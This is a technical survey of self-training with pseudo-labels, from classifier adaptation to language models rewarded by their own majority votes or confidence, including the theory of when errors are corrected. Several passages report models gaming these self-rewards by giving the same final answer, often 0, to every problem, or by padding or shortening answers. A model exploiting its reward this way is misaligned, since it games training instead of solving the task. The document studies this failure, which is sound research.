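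A different mismatch occurs when some unlabeled pictures belong to none of the classes. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 and varied the share of unlabeled pictures that came from other classes. Such a network can only give a truck an animal label, so the pseudo-label is wrong however confident the network is. Oliver and colleagues found that adding mismatched pictures could make a network perform worse than one trained without any unlabeled data.

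### Classifiers that adapt while in use

Some classifiers keep training on unlabeled inputs after deployment. Rusak and colleagues had shown that this can make a classifier much better at recognizing corrupted photographs. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a long-running test in which the type and severity of the corruption keep changing, and ran several adaptation methods on it. All but one eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted, including methods designed to prevent such a collapse.

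Their remedy was to reset the classifier to its original weights at regular intervals and let it start adapting again. This simple method matched or beat the more elaborate ones. Resetting removes the accumulated effect of past updates without changing the images or making any single update more accurate, so its success is strong evidence that the accumulation caused the collapse.

### Which experiments isolate the loop

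The number of rounds matters in the early word lists, in NELL and in long adaptation, but only the resets separate the effect of repeated training from the difficulty of later examples. Ding and colleagues come fairly close to isolating the effect of the loop, because they changed how the model selected pseudo-labels while keeping the data and the initial matches fixed.

The experiments with different seed words isolate the effect of the starting labels, but they don't test the effect of wrong ones because all the seeds were correct. Wen and colleagues' timing test examines wrong early labels more directly but doesn't hold the relative quality of the added labels constant. Gilhuber's and Oliver's comparisons with gold-label training show that unsuitable unlabeled data can do more harm than good. They don't show that the harm grows through feedback, because wrong pseudo-labels could lower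 accuracy even if the model trained on them only once.

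## Language models trained on their own most frequent answer

An image classifier chooses from a fixed set of classes, so its top class can serve as the pseudo-label. A language model solving a math problem writes out its reasoning at length, so two rollouts for the same problem almost never match word for word, but their final answers can match. If 20 of 32 rollouts give 12 as the final answer, 12 can serve as the pseudo-label, provided that the model's frequent answers are right more often than its rare ones.

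### From a label to a reward

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang and colleagues sample several solutions to each problem, keep those that reach the most frequent answer and fine-tune the model on them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that such methods usually stop after one round. If the most frequent answer is wrong, the model trains on it, but the retrained model is not used to produce more training data, so the error has little chance to grow.

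In 2025, two groups moved the vote inside reinforcement learning, where the model votes again before every update. Zuo and colleagues did this in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the very problems it has to solve, without their answers. Shafayat and colleagues call their version Self-Rewarded Training, or SRT. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw a small batch of prompts, usually 16.
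2. Sample several rollouts for each prompt from the current policy, usually 32.
3. Extract the final answer from each rollout and find the most frequent one. Rollouts without a readable answer don't vote, and a prompt with no readable answers drops out.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every rollout that ends in the winning answer and 0 to the others.
5. Update the policy once with these rewards.

With gold labels, the reference answer would replace the vote in step 3. Training with gold labels also samples many rollouts per prompt, so voting requires no extra compute.

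In the update, each rollout's score is its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. If 20 of 32 rollouts agree, the average is 0.625. Those 20 each get a score of +0.375 and the other 12 each get −0.625, so training makes the 20 more likely and the 12 less likely, even if one of the 12 is right. If all 32 agree, every score is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update.

Many researchers use GRPO, an algorithm that also divides these scores by their standard deviation. When 20 rollouts agree, each of the others then gets −1.29, and when 28 agree, each of the others gets −2.65. A correct answer that keeps losing the vote is therefore pushed down more strongly each time it appears as the vote nears unanimity.

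For a single problem, the vote acts much like a hard pseudo-label. Suppose the model chose directly among final answers through a softmax and gave the winning answer probability $p$. The expected reward would be $p$, and its derivative with respect to that answer's logit would be $p(1-p)$. With a hard pseudo-label, the corresponding gradient would be $1-p$. At $p = 0.40$, the two values are 0.24 and 0.60. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, voting therefore moves the logit in the same direction as a hard label, but less strongly when few rollouts support the winner.

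### Rewarding confidence directly

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model for being confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with four such rewards. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in a rollout, $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $\pi_t$ is its whole distribution over possible tokens at that point.

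| Reward | Formula | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi(y_t)$ | The text as a whole was likely |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t)$ | The average token was likely |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | The model had little doubt at each token |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Its distributions were far from the uniform distribution $U$ |

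The two entropy rewards apply Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimization to text. None of the four needs a final answer that a program can compare, so they also suit tasks where voting is impractical.

### What one vote does to the probabilities

He and colleagues work out the effect of a vote from a common training objective, which adds up the expected reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_k$:

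$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing. This means that $r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_k(y)}$ has the same value for every rollout $y$, and so

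$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Rollouts that end in the winning answer have a reward of 1, so their probability grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before the division by $Z$. The others have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. If the winning answer had a total probability of $p$, it now has

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

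Each round multiplies the odds of the winning answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. The other answers split the remaining probability in the same proportions as before.

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that a wrong answer wins the vote with a probability of 0.40, while the correct answer has 0.30.

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
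| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At the start, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight samples is correct, a measure called pass@8 (or pass@k for k samples). After three rounds, pass@8 is only 25%, although the correct answer's initial probability was only 0.10 below that of the most frequent answer.

The value $\beta = 1$ only keeps the arithmetic simple. The paper's default runs have no KL penalty. When He and colleagues added one, they gave it a weight of 0.005, which makes the factor $e^{200}$, so a fully optimized round would give practically all the probability to the winning answer. Real training shifts the probabilities much more slowly because it takes only one small gradient step per vote.

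The effect of repeated rounds also depends on measuring the penalty from the newest policy each time. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ would stay at 0.64 no matter how many rounds followed.

### Does the winner always take everything?

He and colleagues state a theorem about this process that assumes the same answer wins every vote and its probability rises in every round. They conclude that this probability converges to 1, and that its distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. The final policy gives only the answer that won the first vote, and it keeps the original model's relative probabilities for the different ways of reaching that answer.

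A steady rise in the winning answer's probability is not enough to support this conclusion. The probability could go from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, with each increase half the previous one. The same answer would always win and its probability would keep rising, but it would never pass 0.5.

The proof in the paper's appendix makes the stronger assumption that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance from $p$ to $p'$. In the counterexample with $\beta = 1$, the updates cover about 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 of that distance, and the fraction keeps falling toward zero. Under the stronger assumption, the probability converges to 1, but the rate in the theorem applies only if every update covers the whole distance. If each update covers a tenth of it and $\beta = 1$, the gap between the probability and 1 eventually shrinks by about 6% per round instead of 63%.

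Ordinary gradient steps do not always meet the stronger assumption either. In the softmax example above, the push $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, so the probability still converges to 1 but more slowly than the theorem predicts.

In practice, a small lead can grow very large. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the rollouts. After 50 steps, the same answers had between 98.5% and 99.8%. Chance hardly affects a vote with that many rollouts, but runs usually have only eight, so an answer with a narrow lead can lose some votes by chance.

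They also ran a larger set of single-problem experiments, this time with the trajectory-level entropy reward. They trained the model on each of 25 problems for 100 updates and tracked its greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next token. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more confident in an answer that was already right or in one that stayed wrong.

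The direction of change seemed to depend on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually correct. These runs support the theorem only indirectly, since they did not use majority voting. For most of the other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof, and the sketch does not cover self-certainty.

### Accuracy rises before it falls

Sharpening can raise accuracy for a while. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. On two of the training sets, SRT matched the best accuracy they got with gold labels. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 difficult competition problems, SRT kept pace with gold-label training at first. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what gold labels eventually gave, and then fell while gold-label training kept improving the model. At its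 peak on each set, SRT had roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

The decline on DAPO coincided with a sudden jump in SRT's own reward and in the KL divergence from the original model. A policy can get a perfect reward under the voting objective by giving the same answer to every problem, because its rollouts then always agree. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse after more than two passes through one of the other training sets.

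In the experiment, performance peaked at nearly the same step on several tests, so a small set of gold-labeled problems can show when to stop. Gold labels for 1% of DAPO were enough. Stopping early preserves the gains, but it still requires some gold labels, and training ends while the model could have learned more from true rewards.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each of the five rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the batch size for each weight update. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. With majority voting, a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

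Using more rollouts per vote made the model less stable. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More rollouts identify the model's most frequent answer more reliably, but this only helps if that answer is right. He and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to the stronger and more consistent push toward the most frequent answer.

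They conclude that the settings determine when a model collapses, not whether it does, but their results include some exceptions. With the self-certainty reward, the model remained stable at every number of rollouts they tried, though it hardly improved. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on worked reasoning was also still receiving mostly correct rewards when its majority-vote run ended. Both might have collapsed in longer runs, but the experiments don't show that collapse is inevitable.

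Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) got worse results with self-certainty in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where training collapsed in every combination of model and subject they tried. Majority voting worked for them only with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra training in mathematics, which improved on both mathematics and science problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science but collapsed after 500 steps. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

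Training before the voting stage changed this outcome. Rahman and colleagues took the base version of the Llama model, trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This version improved under majority voting, but a version fine-tuned on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not.

### Short answers, repetition and a single answer for everything

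The choice of reward affects how a model fails. The probability reward is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a rollout, so it favors short rollouts. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.35 for a rollout of 10 tokens and about 0.00003 for one of 100. In the experiments by He and colleagues, models trained with this reward became confident and gave overly brief answers.

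The two entropy rewards average over the tokens, which removes this preference for brevity but lets a model raise its reward by repeating text. Suppose the tokens in a 50-token solution have a geometric mean probability of 0.70. If the model adds 50 repeated tokens at 0.99 each, the mean rises to 0.83, although the extra text adds nothing to the solution. He and colleagues found that models trained with these rewards filled their answers with repeated text.

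Majority voting and self-certainty damaged the models more slowly in those experiments. Voting uses only the final answer, so a model gains nothing directly from shortening or padding its reasoning. The model can still make its rollouts agree by always giving the same final answer.

Rahman and colleagues show this in two rollouts from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. One problem asks for a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculates that the solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model derives the correct formula and again answers 0. Both rollouts received the full reward because every other rollout for the same problem also ended in 0.

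In these two cases, the collapse left the reasoning intact and ruined only the final answer. Collapse did more damage to the 7-billion-parameter model that Shafayat and colleagues trained, which then wrote nearly random text followed by a template answer that hardly depended on the problem. A test that checks only final answers can't distinguish these cases, because measured accuracy can be near zero in all of them.

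The convergence theorem doesn't explain this kind of failure, because it assumes that the model's most frequent answer to each problem never changes. Under that assumption, accuracy on the training problems would end up at the original model's maj@k, the accuracy of its most frequent answer among k samples. That can be lower than the original model's average accuracy if many correct answers narrowly lose the vote, but the trained model would still give different answers to different problems. A model that answers 0 to everything has changed its most frequent answer on many problems, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

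This probably happens because errors spread through shared weights. Once 0 starts winning votes on several problems, training on each of them pushes the model toward answering 0. Solving each problem correctly also earns a high reward, but it requires a different answer every time. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that giving the same answer to every problem becomes attractive when it is easier to learn than the actual task.

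They also tested whether repeated voting contributes to the collapse. They trained with fresh rollouts but kept the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, which suggests that renewing the labels contributed to the collapse.

Fixed labels alone don't make training safe, however. He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates on these stored rollouts, using the original votes as labels. The majority-vote reward rose to 1, and accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. One difference is that their rollouts became increasingly outdated as the policy changed. Training on votes from fresh rollouts collapsed within 20 steps when they split each batch into similarly tiny updates.

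### Small sets of problems

The amount of training data also affects whether a model collapses. He and colleagues trained with majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds and got the same result each time. Training on a small set can improve performance on other problems even when almost all the majority answers in the set are wrong.

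The models trained on small datasets did overfit, as one might expect, and their rollouts soon agreed on nearly every training problem. But unanimous votes give zero scores under SRT, so further training changed the weights little. He and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. They suggest that the model adjusts its answers to a few particular problems without changing its general behavior. With a large set, there are still problems on which the rollouts disagree, and a general habit of giving the same answer is rewarded on all of them.

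Test-time training usually involves small sets. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a single mathematics competition, without the answers, and saw no collapse. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, and its accuracy stayed high. However, its gain over a majority vote among the original model's answers was limited. Much of the benefit was that the model could now give in one attempt the answer that the original model would have reached by voting.

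### Time to collapse as a measurement

Whether sharpening helps depends on how often a model's most frequent answers are right, which He and colleagues estimate from when the model collapses. They train a model with majority voting and track its reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the gold label. They call the step at which this accuracy falls below 1% the Model Collapse Step.

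Some rewards can still be correct when the majority vote is wrong. In the worked example, rollouts with the wrong majority answer are rewarded, and those with the correct answer are not. The remaining 30% of rollouts are also wrong and correctly get no reward, so reward accuracy on that problem starts at 30%. It falls to 3% after three rounds and below 1% after five. Over a whole training set, reward accuracy falls below 1% only when nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers.

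He and colleagues tested the measure on seven models from three families. Models that collapsed later when trained on their majority-vote answers also gained more from ordinary training with gold labels. The step at which a model collapsed predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of how much a model could improve. To save time, they used very small update batches, which made the models collapse after 14 to 195 steps. The seven short runs together used about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training with gold labels.

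They also say the measure needs no gold labels, but this conflicts with their definition of reward accuracy, which compares every reward with the true one. The measure saves computation but still requires labels. Someone without reference answers could instead watch for the jump in reward and KL divergence that accompanied SRT's collapse, but that would be a different measure and would need its own test.

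Seven models is also a small sample, and part of the correlation could reflect general differences between the three families. The collapse step depends on the number of rollouts and the size of the updates, so only runs with identical settings are comparable. He and colleagues found that the models' ranking changed little when they varied these settings, so the measure is more useful for choosing between models than for describing any one of them.

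## When unlabeled data corrects a labeller's errors and when it keeps them

A pseudo-label adds no outside information about its own example, because the model computes it from the input alone. Yet a student often becomes more accurate than the teacher whose labels it learned from. The improvement comes from the unlabeled inputs as a group, which show where examples are crowded or sparse and which ones resemble each other. As Grandvalet and Bengio argued, this information helps only if the arrangement of the inputs is related to the labels.

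Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe a case in which self-training has no effect. If training only minimizes the number of misclassified examples, the current classifier is still the best solution after its pseudo-labels join the training set, because it makes no errors on them. Self-training therefore needs another criterion to change the classifier, such as a preference for boundaries far from any data point. Whether that criterion corrects errors depends on how the inputs are arranged.

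### The cluster assumption

Photographs of deer and horses can be drawn as dots on a sheet of paper, with similar photographs close together. The deer form a cluster on the left and the horses a cluster on the right, with an almost empty strip between them. A classifier trained on four gold labels draws a line that follows the strip at the top but cuts through the bottom of the deer cluster, so it labels the deer on the wrong side as horses. If training then pushes the line away from all the dots, the line moves into the strip and those deer get the right label.

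Unlabeled data can correct a labeller's errors because of the cluster assumption, which Chapelle and colleagues define as the assumption that points in the same cluster are likely to be of the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run where inputs are rare. In their example of handwritten zeros and ones, a digit exactly on the boundary would be a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. The assumption still allows a class to consist of several clusters.

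A worse first line could run across both clouds from left to right. The nearest gap might then be the one between animals in snow and animals on grass, and the same pressure would move the line into it. The assumption that the true boundary lies in a gap can also be false, as in Grandvalet and Bengio's artificial dataset, where the boundary ran through the middle of each cluster.

### Expansion and the bound on the student's error

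In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen, Chen and Ma turn this picture into a bound that also covers deep networks. They call two pictures neighbors if small alterations, such as a crop or a shift, can make them coincide. The neighborhood $N(V)$ of a set $V$ contains all the neighbors of its members. A class $i$ expands by a factor $c$ if every set $V$ up to a given size satisfies

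$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

where $P_i(V)$ is the share of the class that lies in $V$. With $c = 6$, any 5% of the deer photographs have neighborhoods that cover at least 30% of all deer photographs. An isolated clump of deer with no neighbors outside itself violates the condition.

The second assumption is separation: a small alteration changes the true class for at most a small share $\mu$ of the inputs.

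The student $G$ then learns from the teacher $T$ by minimizing

$$L(G) = \frac{c+1}{c-1}\,D(G,T) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G) - \text{Err}(T)$$

Here $D(G,T)$ is the share of inputs on which the student $G$ and the teacher $T$ disagree, and $R(G)$ is the share on which some small alteration changes the student's answer. The last term, the teacher's true error, is the same for every student, so it doesn't need to be known for training. Wei and colleagues prove that $\text{Err}(G) \le L(G)$ for any student if the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class and sets no larger than its set of errors expand by a factor above 3. The $c$ in the formula is the smaller of this factor and $1/\bar a$, where $\bar a$ is the teacher's error rate on its worst class.

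To get the bound, compare the student with a perfect classifier, which disagrees with the teacher on exactly $\text{Err}(T)$ of the inputs and has an inconsistency of at most $\mu$. Since $\frac{c+1}{c-1} - 1 = \frac{2}{c-1}$, its value of $L$ is at most the right-hand side below, and a student that minimizes $L$ can't have a higher one:

$$\text{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(T) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

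At $c = 3$ the first factor is exactly 1, so only a larger $c$ can guarantee an improvement.

For Gaussian classes, Wei and colleagues get $c = 6$ for sets of up to 16% of a class, if neighbors can be up to three standard deviations apart. Among sets that hold the same share of the class, the one with the smallest neighborhood is everything on one side of a flat cut. A cut that takes in 16% of a Gaussian lies one standard deviation short of the center. Adding the neighbors moves the cut three standard deviations, to two past the center, where it takes in 97.7% of the class, just over six times as much.

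If the teacher mislabels 10% of every class, the student's error is at most $0.4 \times 10\% + 2.4\mu$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of pictures that lie close to another class. When $\mu = 0.5\%$, this bound is 5.2%. When $\mu$ is above 2.5%, the bound is higher than the teacher's 10% error.

The bound is much weaker when the teacher's errors are uneven across classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the teacher's average error is still 10%, but it mislabels 30% of one class. Then $c$ can't exceed 3.33 however well the data expands, and the bound's first term alone rises from 4% to 8.6%.

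### Where the errors have to be a minority

The proof is simplest for a student that never changes its answer between neighbors. Let $V$ be the inputs on which this student repeats the teacher's mistakes. The student must also be wrong on $V$'s neighbors in the same class, including those that the teacher labeled correctly. Wei and colleagues show that if $V$ is larger than $\text{Err}(T)/(c-1)$, these correctly labeled neighbors are larger in total than $V$. The student then contradicts more of the teacher's labels on these neighbors than it matches in $V$, so a perfect classifier would fit the pseudo-labels better. For the best-fitting student, $V$ can therefore be no larger than $\text{Err}(T)/(c-1)$. The same limit applies to the new errors the student makes, which is why the bound has a factor of 2.

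The theorem requires fewer than a third of the labels in each class to be wrong, and every large enough set of repeated errors to have an even larger set of correct neighbors. It doesn't require most labels around each photograph to be right. Errors can therefore persist in a group such as the 40 near-identical deer discussed earlier, 30 of which are labeled "horse".

Their inequality also has a consequence for the teacher. Putting the teacher in place of the student makes $D$ zero, and rearranging gives

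$$\text{Err}(T) \le \frac{c}{c-1}\,R(T)$$

With $c = 6$, a teacher that mislabels 10% of the pictures must change its answer under some small alteration on at least 8.3% of all pictures. The regions it mislabels border regions it labels correctly, and its answer switches between them. Requiring consistent answers can therefore expose errors that the teacher makes with high confidence.

The theorem applies to the student that minimizes $L$ over all possible pictures, but ordinary training may not find that student. $R$ also depends on the worst alteration of each picture, whereas most methods try a random one. Expansion can't hold on the training set, where pictures are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues instead searched the output of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbors for misclassified pictures, much closer than anything among 100,000 training pictures.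 The typical cases they show make the expansion assumption plausible for images but don't measure $c$.

The bound also does not automatically carry over to a second round. It limits only the overall error, and with ten equally common classes, a student with an overall error of 5.2% could be wrong on 52% of one class, which would disqualify it as the next teacher.

Consistency training without a teacher needs only $c > 1$, because there are no wrong labels to correct. But a classifier that gives every input the same class is perfectly consistent. Wei and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring each class to receive a minimum share of the predictions, much as Arazo and colleagues do with their penalty on the average prediction.

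### Gaussian clouds and the starting point

Researchers can analyze self-training mathematically over many rounds when the setting is simple enough. They usually choose a linear classifier and two round clusters of inputs, equal in size and centered at $m$ and $-m$. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) analyzes this case. Its method multiplies each input by its pseudo-label, $+1$ or $-1$, and averages the results to get the classifier's new direction.

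With gold labels, this average would be $m$, the best possible direction. With pseudo-labels from a classifier that has error rate $e$, the part of $m$ perpendicular to the current direction shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2e$. As long as $e$ is below one half, wrong labels slow the correction but don't reverse it.

When two Gaussian clouds have centers two standard deviations from the boundary, a classifier that starts 45° off misclassifies 7.9% of inputs. After one round of self-training on unlimited unlabeled data, it is about 6° off and its error is 2.34%, compared with 2.28% for the best classifier. On the same data, a classifier that starts worse than chance turns toward $-m$, the opposite of the best direction, and ends up with nearly every label reversed.

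Oymak and Gulcu show that with limited data, both the gap between the classes and regularization (a penalty on large weights) matter, and that without regularization self-training may fail to find the features that identify the class. In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out that this earlier work doesn't prove convergence to the best classifier. They prove it for gradient descent that recomputes the pseudo-labels at every step and rescales the weights to a fixed length, so that the loss can't fall just because the weights grew.

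If the initial labeller's error is below a constant, the self-training method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error with about $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabeled examples, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. When the clouds of data points are far enough apart, a number of gold labels proportional to $d$ is enough to train this initial labeller, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

However, the constant is only about 0.16% for Gaussian clouds by Frei and colleagues' formula, even with the most favorable loss. The calculation above suggests that self-training can succeed from a much less accurate initial labeller, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that a low enough starting error suffices than as an estimate of how low it must be.

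### Features that only seem to matter

A bad start does more damage when the data contains a misleading feature. Chen and colleagues study a classifier trained on gold-labeled data with such a feature, for example a digit's color when it usually matches the digit's class. In the unlabeled data, color is unrelated to class. They prove that self-training drives the weight on color toward zero if the classifier starts out decently accurate and relies on color only a little.

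Self-training can reduce a classifier's reliance on color even though nothing in the loss penalizes using it. The simplified loss is $e^{-|t|}$, where $t$ is the classifier's score and its sign gives the predicted class. If a digit's shape contributes 3 to the score and its random color adds or subtracts 1, the average loss is $(e^{-2} + e^{-4})/2 = 0.077$, compared with $e^{-3} = 0.050$ without color, so training reduces the weight on color. If the shape contributes 0, the loss is 0.37 with color and 1 without it, so training increases the weight. If the shape contributes 10, the two losses differ by only about 0.00002, which has practically no effect on the weight.

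The digits that stop the classifier from relying on color are therefore those it classifies with fairly high but not complete confidence. Chen and colleagues assume that the data contains enough of these digits, which rules out the failure described earlier, in which a few uncertain examples determine the weight.

Their experiments show both outcomes. When color matched the class for 95% of the digits in the gold-labeled set, self-training on randomly colored digits raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When color matched for 97%, accuracy fell from 72% to 67%. This small change in the gold-labeled set reversed the effect of self-training, but it altered both the starting accuracy and the network's reliance on color, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the reversal.

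### More unlabeled data for the wrong model

In these examples the classifier could represent the right answer. Self-training can also fail because the model's assumptions about the data are wrong. Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, study models that assume each class follows a distribution of a given form and fit these distributions to labeled and unlabeled data together. They show that unlabeled data can raise the error even where more gold labels would lower it.

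Suppose a model assumes that each class forms one round cluster, but the photographs cluster mainly by day and night, with deer and horses in both groups. Trained on gold labels alone, the model places its two clusters to separate deer from horses as well as it can. If 99% of the data is unlabeled, the best fit depends mostly on how well the clusters describe the photographs themselves, and one cluster for day and one for night describes them better. More unlabeled photographs only reinforce this split. Cozman et al. attribute the harm to increased bias, an error that remains however much data there is.

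### Strong students with weak teachers

Pseudo-labels can also come from a weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the output of weaker ones and found that the students often did better than their teachers. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan propose that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it can't fit them without making additional errors elsewhere.

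Their bound resembles the one above, but they apply it to each class separately. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error on the class, and $D$ the share of its labels that the student contradicts. Let $k$ measure how far correct labels reach: if the student is right on a large set of correctly labeled examples, that set's neighbors must include at least $k$ times the same share of the mislabeled ones. For a student that gives neighbors the same answer,

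$$\text{Err}(\text{student}) \le D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}k\right)$$

The test used film reviews and an extremely crude teacher, which labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained language model's text representation. Neighbors were paraphrases. The bounds below come from a tighter version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs.

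| True class | Teacher's error | $k$ | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where correct labels reached fewer of the mislabeled reviews. It also learned to classify reviews the teacher had skipped, with error rates of 16% and 29%. Two classes are too few to establish that $k$ predicts correction, but the difference is in the expected direction.

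The design of the student matters as much as the data. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier based on single words could fit every pseudo-label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else. The danger is greater in ordinary self-training, because a student with the same design as its teacher can always reproduce the teacher's labels exactly. Something else has to prevent this copying, such as the consistency term in Wei and colleagues' objective.

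*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds bounds on calibration as well as accuracy. It concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long, or it will overfit the teacher's labels. For problems with numerical outputs, it proves that under certain assumptions the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

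### Sharpening in language models

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the gain a language model can get from training on its own answers is computational. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but searching for its most likely response can be intractable because there are so many possible texts. Training can store the result of that search in the model's weights.

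Their simplest method samples $N$ responses to each prompt from the original model, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes the model on these. How many samples it needs depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the original model's most likely response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $C$ is 100, and 300 samples will include it 95% of the time. Rare cases dominate the average. If the probability is 10% on 99 prompts out of 100 and one in a million on the last, $C$ is about 10,000.

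Huang and colleagues prove that, with a large enough number of samples proportional to $C$, the fine-tuned model gives almost all its probability to $y^\star(x)$ on almost all prompts. This assumes that the model can represent the distribution of the selected responses. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the original model and looks up the probabilities it assigns needs a number of samples that grows with $C$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can sometimes avoid this dependence on $C$.

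The guarantee concerns the model's most likely response, which may be wrong and may differ from the majority answer. If three solutions that end in 12 have a probability of 0.1 each and one that ends in 15 has 0.2, voting favors 12 and sharpening favors 15. This result and He and colleagues' convergence theorem for repeated voting both describe what training converges to, but neither implies that the resulting answer is correct.

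Huang and colleagues report evidence that likely responses tend to be good ones. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from 2024, assigned noticeably higher probability to correct mathematical solutions than to incorrect ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples also often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. These results are averages, so a wrong answer may still be the most likely one on some prompts.

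### Which conditions one can check without gold labels

No test that uses only inputs and model outputs can confirm that errors will be corrected. The same photographs would produce the same test results whether the true classes were deer and horses or snow and grass. Some of the individual conditions are still open to measurement:

| Condition for correction | Can one check it without gold labels? |
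|---|---|
| The teacher is accurate enough on every class | No |
| Gaps between clusters coincide with class boundaries | Only that the gaps exist |
| Mislabeled examples have enough correctly labeled neighbors | No. Someone must first sort the labels into right and wrong |
| The student gives neighbors the same answer | Yes, though random alterations miss some failures |
| The student doesn't simply copy the teacher | Yes, by counting disagreements, but not which of the two is right |
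| The classifier relies little on a misleading feature | Yes, if one knows the feature and can vary it, for example by recoloring digits |
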